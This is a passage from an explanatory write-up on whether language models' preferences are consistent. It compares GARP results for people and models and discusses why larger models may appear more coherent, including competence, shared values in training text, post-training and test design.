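Results also vary between studies. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that assigning models different occupations and backgrounds had no significant effect on the models' scores, while Andrews describes a 2025 study in which specialist roles made choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that such results change with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

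People often fail the strict version of the test even when their average index score is high. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) describes an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, although the average index was 0.870. A model that predicted the other 134 people well would have to predict choices that no utility function explains. If models choose more consistently than people, accurate imitation of individual people can't fully explain that consistency.

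### Why larger models look more coherent

One explanation is general competence. A model that can multiply a prize by its probability will choose consistently whenever the options state both, because expected money is a utility function. The tests of gambles support this explanation, since reasoning made choices follow expected value much more closely. But it can't explain consistent preferences about kayaks or moral principles, where there is nothing to calculate.

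Another possibility is that people agree about many things. If more than half of the writers in a corpus share one ranking, the most likely answer for every pair follows that ranking, so the answers cannot form a cycle. A larger model that predicts these writers more accurately will look more coherent, although the loss does not reward coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because their pretraining text overlaps. The moral choices partly fit this account. Physical harm was the worst or second-worst violation in 28 of the 36 sets with a single ranking, while the models disagreed much more about sanctity, and people probably disagree more about it too.

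The similarity between models could also come from post-training, because developers train most assistants toward similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found some preferences that developers have no obvious reason to reward. Models chose the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and usually preferred abstract, reflective questions to practical requests. The researchers had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether these preferences came from pretraining or were a side effect of later training.

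Fine-tuning can clearly change preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, using the loss

−v log P(A) − (1 − v) log P(B)

where v is the share of six simulated citizens who chose option A. The model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This loss is a proper score whose outcomes are votes, and the researchers drew new citizens for each question. If the votes had formed a cycle, lowering the loss would have taught the model that cycle.

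Test design also affects the size of the trend. Forced choice removes answers such as "neither" and "it depends", position bias can create or hide cycles, and averaging can produce a ranking that doesn't appear in any single set of choices. These effects probably don't explain the whole trend, since the correlation for the Quora questions remained fairly strong after the researchers excluded the most biased models, but they make published cycle rates hard to compare.

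Competence and shared values in the text seem the most plausible main causes, and neither requires pressure toward coherent preferences. The main studies of cycles tested only post-trained models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found no study that had run GARP tests directly on models trained with the alignment methods it discusses. Comparing base and post-trained versions would be most informative on subjects where people's majority preferences are known to form a cycle. A base model that predicts people well should reproduce the cycle, so if the post-trained version didn't, post-training would be the likely cause.
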